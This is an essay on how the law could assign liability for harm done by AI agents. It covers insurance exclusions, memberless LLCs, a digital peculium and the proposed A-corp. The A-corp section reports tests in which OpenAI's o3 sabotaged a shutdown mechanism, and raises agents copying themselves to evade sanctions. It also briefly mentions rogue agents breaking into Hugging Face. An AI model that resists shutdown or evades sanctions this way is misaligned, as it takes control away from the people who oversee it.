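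Finally, a court can "lift the corporate veil" and make an owner pay her company's debts. Courts rarely do this just because a company is poor. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi alleged that its owner had split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. The court held that this was not enough to make the owner personally liable. The pedestrian would have had to show, for example, that the owner was running the business as his own and ignoring the companies. Marta would probably avoid personal liability too if she kept her company's money separate from hers. The case also shows that compulsory insurance does little for victims if the required minimum is too low.

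### What insurers were offering in 2026

All of these remedies except the last work better if insurers are willing to cover agents. Many existing policies neither include nor exclude AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) has contributors from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Rosanes, it found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may come from conventional policies not designed to cover them. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents and would benefit if businesses thought their ordinary policies were inadequate.

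Some insurers are preparing to end silent cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has produced three optional exclusions. One of them, *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI, which it defines as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including code. Agents built on language models fit this definition, whether or not a human checked their work. Personal and advertising injury includes defamation, so an insurer using this wording could refuse to cover a defamation claim over a post like the one about the matplotlib maintainer.

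The other two exclusions deal with bodily injury and property damage, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). In July 2026, a vice president at the parent company of the Insurance Services Office did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors, officers and professionals. The exclusion applies to any use of AI, including a policyholder's breach of a legal duty concerning AI. A director with such a policy might have to pay for her own defence if shareholders accused her of failing to oversee the company's agents.

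The shops' own insurance might not help either. According to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, most cyber policies require an unauthorised human actor or malicious code deployed by a human attacker, and the break-in at Hugging Face does not clearly meet either condition. By late August, some cyber insurers were considering redefining their policies, according to Cyber Daily's *Cyber insurers change policies to cover rogue AI agents* (2026).

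New policies are also appearing. Reinsurance News describes one from Armilla, with support from Lloyd's of London, that covers losses from an AI model's behaviour, including the actions of autonomous agents. AIUC combines insurance with a technical standard and independent audits, in which testers try to make the agents leak data or act dangerously. It bases its prices on how safe the system is, according to Fortune (2025). Pricing of this kind would make Marta take the precaution.

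But Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that such pricing is difficult because agents leave a thin audit trail and don't always behave the same way in the same circumstances. Better records would therefore help a company get insurance as well as explain itself. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, adds that the largest possible losses may be excessive. Many businesses use the same few models, so one fault could harm thousands of policyholders at once.

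*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates. For catastrophes, it suggests an insurer owned jointly by the leading developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a disaster happens, and government support. Rosanes reports that the study's scenario, which is not a forecast, involves a severe event causing about $100 billion in direct losses.

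### A company with no human members

Marta's company at least has Marta. Bayern argued in 2014 that American law may already allow a company with no human owner at all. It might work like this:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member, which means its only owner.
2. The operating agreement, the contract that governs the LLC, provides that the company will do whatever a particular program decides.
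3. The agreement also provides that the LLC will continue if it has no members.
4. The founder withdraws.

The third step is surprising because, under a model statute that several states had adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But this rule is not on the statute's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change. Only one state would have to allow LLCs without members, because the law of the place where a company was formed generally governs its internal affairs, even in other states. The software could then own property, sign contracts and hire a lawyer through the LLC.

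Courts might refuse to accept an LLC with no members. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, answers critics who expect courts to find a way to prevent it. In a shorter piece, Bayern (2019) asks how such an LLC really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously, and so in practice can never act. One difference is that the thousands of members would still lose their investment if the company had to pay damages. When a company with no members runs out of money, the only people who lose anything are those it harmed.

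Under Bayern's proposal, a state could let the LLC keep operating only if it pays an annual fee, provides a digital address for legal documents and satisfies court judgments. These conditions would make the LLC easier to sue than ownerless software, but the threat of closure is no deterrent once the LLC has lost everything.

### The Roman peculium

Roman law had a similar arrangement for slaves, who were not legal persons but often ran businesses. A master could give a slave a fund, the *peculium*, to manage. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) states that the master was liable only up to the fund's value for deals related to it, but was liable in full if the slave had acted on the master's direct orders.

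*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests a "digital peculium" for AI agents, similar to money in escrow. An agent could be required to have registered capital or insurance to cover damage it might cause. The requirement is essential because if Marta could choose the size of the fund, she would choose €50,000 and the shops would be no better off. The Roman exception for direct orders would seldom lift the limit, because hardly anyone gives direct orders in a fully agentic workflow.

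### Making the AI responsible

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a new kind of company that humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Every action would need a digital certificate, and the law would treat anything done with that certificate as the company's act. The owners would have to disclose who they are, unlike the owners of many American LLCs.

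| Test | A-corp | LLC with no members |
|---|---|---|
| Can be identified | Yes, along with its human owners | Yes, if it is registered, but there is no human owner |
| Can explain the outcome | Its agents can give reasons, but these may be wrong | The same |
| Could have prevented it | Its managing agent could; its owners could have set limits | The software could, but no human member could |
| Can face consequences | Up to the value of its assets, which its owners also lose | Up to the value of its assets, with no loss to any owner |

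The case for the A-corp starts from the fact that humans can't watch everything their agents do. Punishing an owner for harm she couldn't realistically have prevented doesn't deter that harm. But an agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so a competent agent would avoid acts that cost its company money, even if it didn't care about the law. It would also be careful about which other agents it trusted with the company's certificate. A-corps that were bad at this would run out of money and disappear.

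This argument requires agents to respond to incentives, but not to be conscious. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the prompt added that shutdown would mean the model never ran again, models that already resisted did so more often. These results suggest that some models act to keep running, but they don't show that an agent busy with a task would hold back because its company might have to pay damages two years later.

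*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns that an agent facing a sanction could copy itself and obtain new credentials, like the owner of a failed company who starts another one the next day. The A-corp partly addresses this, since a copy without the certificate can't spend the company's money. But an A-corp with €50,000 would have the same incentives as Marta's company, and even a perfectly rational agent would not spend €20,000 to avoid an expected loss of €1,000.

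The main objection is that humans would use such companies to shield themselves from liability. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that legal personality for AI could let people "hide behind synthetic fronts". Its example is the European Parliament's suggestion that "electronic persons" might bear liability for harm. It also denies that commerce needs AI to have legal personality, since software already makes trades and contracts for humans. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns of "empty remedies against assetless AI defendants", though it accepts that compulsory insurance could reduce the danger.

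Arbel and colleagues reply that owners with limited liability would still lose their stake, and that courts could still hold them responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. They add that the law could make owners liable without limit if that proved inadequate. This is a fair answer to the claim that an A-corp must shield its owners, but it is less convincing for harm they could not have prevented. An owner who can't control what her agents do on a given night can still decide whether to run them, and how many, and full liability would make her weigh that decision properly.

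The proposal therefore looks most useful for identifying who is behind an agent and least useful where the company has little money. Compulsory insurance would help in those cases, but Marta's ordinary company could buy the same insurance without any new kind of legal person. Agents also do not need legal personality to have legal duties. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others to impose duties directly on agents without necessarily making them legal persons. Developers would build the agents to refuse illegal orders.

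### Laws against AI personhood

No country currently treats an AI agent as a legal person, according to Li. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill's sponsor wanted to stop companies shifting "accidents onto the AI". In September, a Kentucky legislator proposed that nobody should be able to use AI as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

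Tony Rost, who wrote the Regulatory Review article, shares the concern about liability but objects to making these laws permanent. He proposes that they expire after, say, ten years unless legislators renew them, because scientists may learn more about whether AI systems can have experiences. This is a reasonable precaution that would not weaken the laws in the meantime.

Ohio's bill would prevent AI systems from owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). That would rule out an A-corp and probably an LLC controlled by software. But Marta's company would still be legal, because she is its human owner and director and the agents are its tools, so the shops would still get €500 each.
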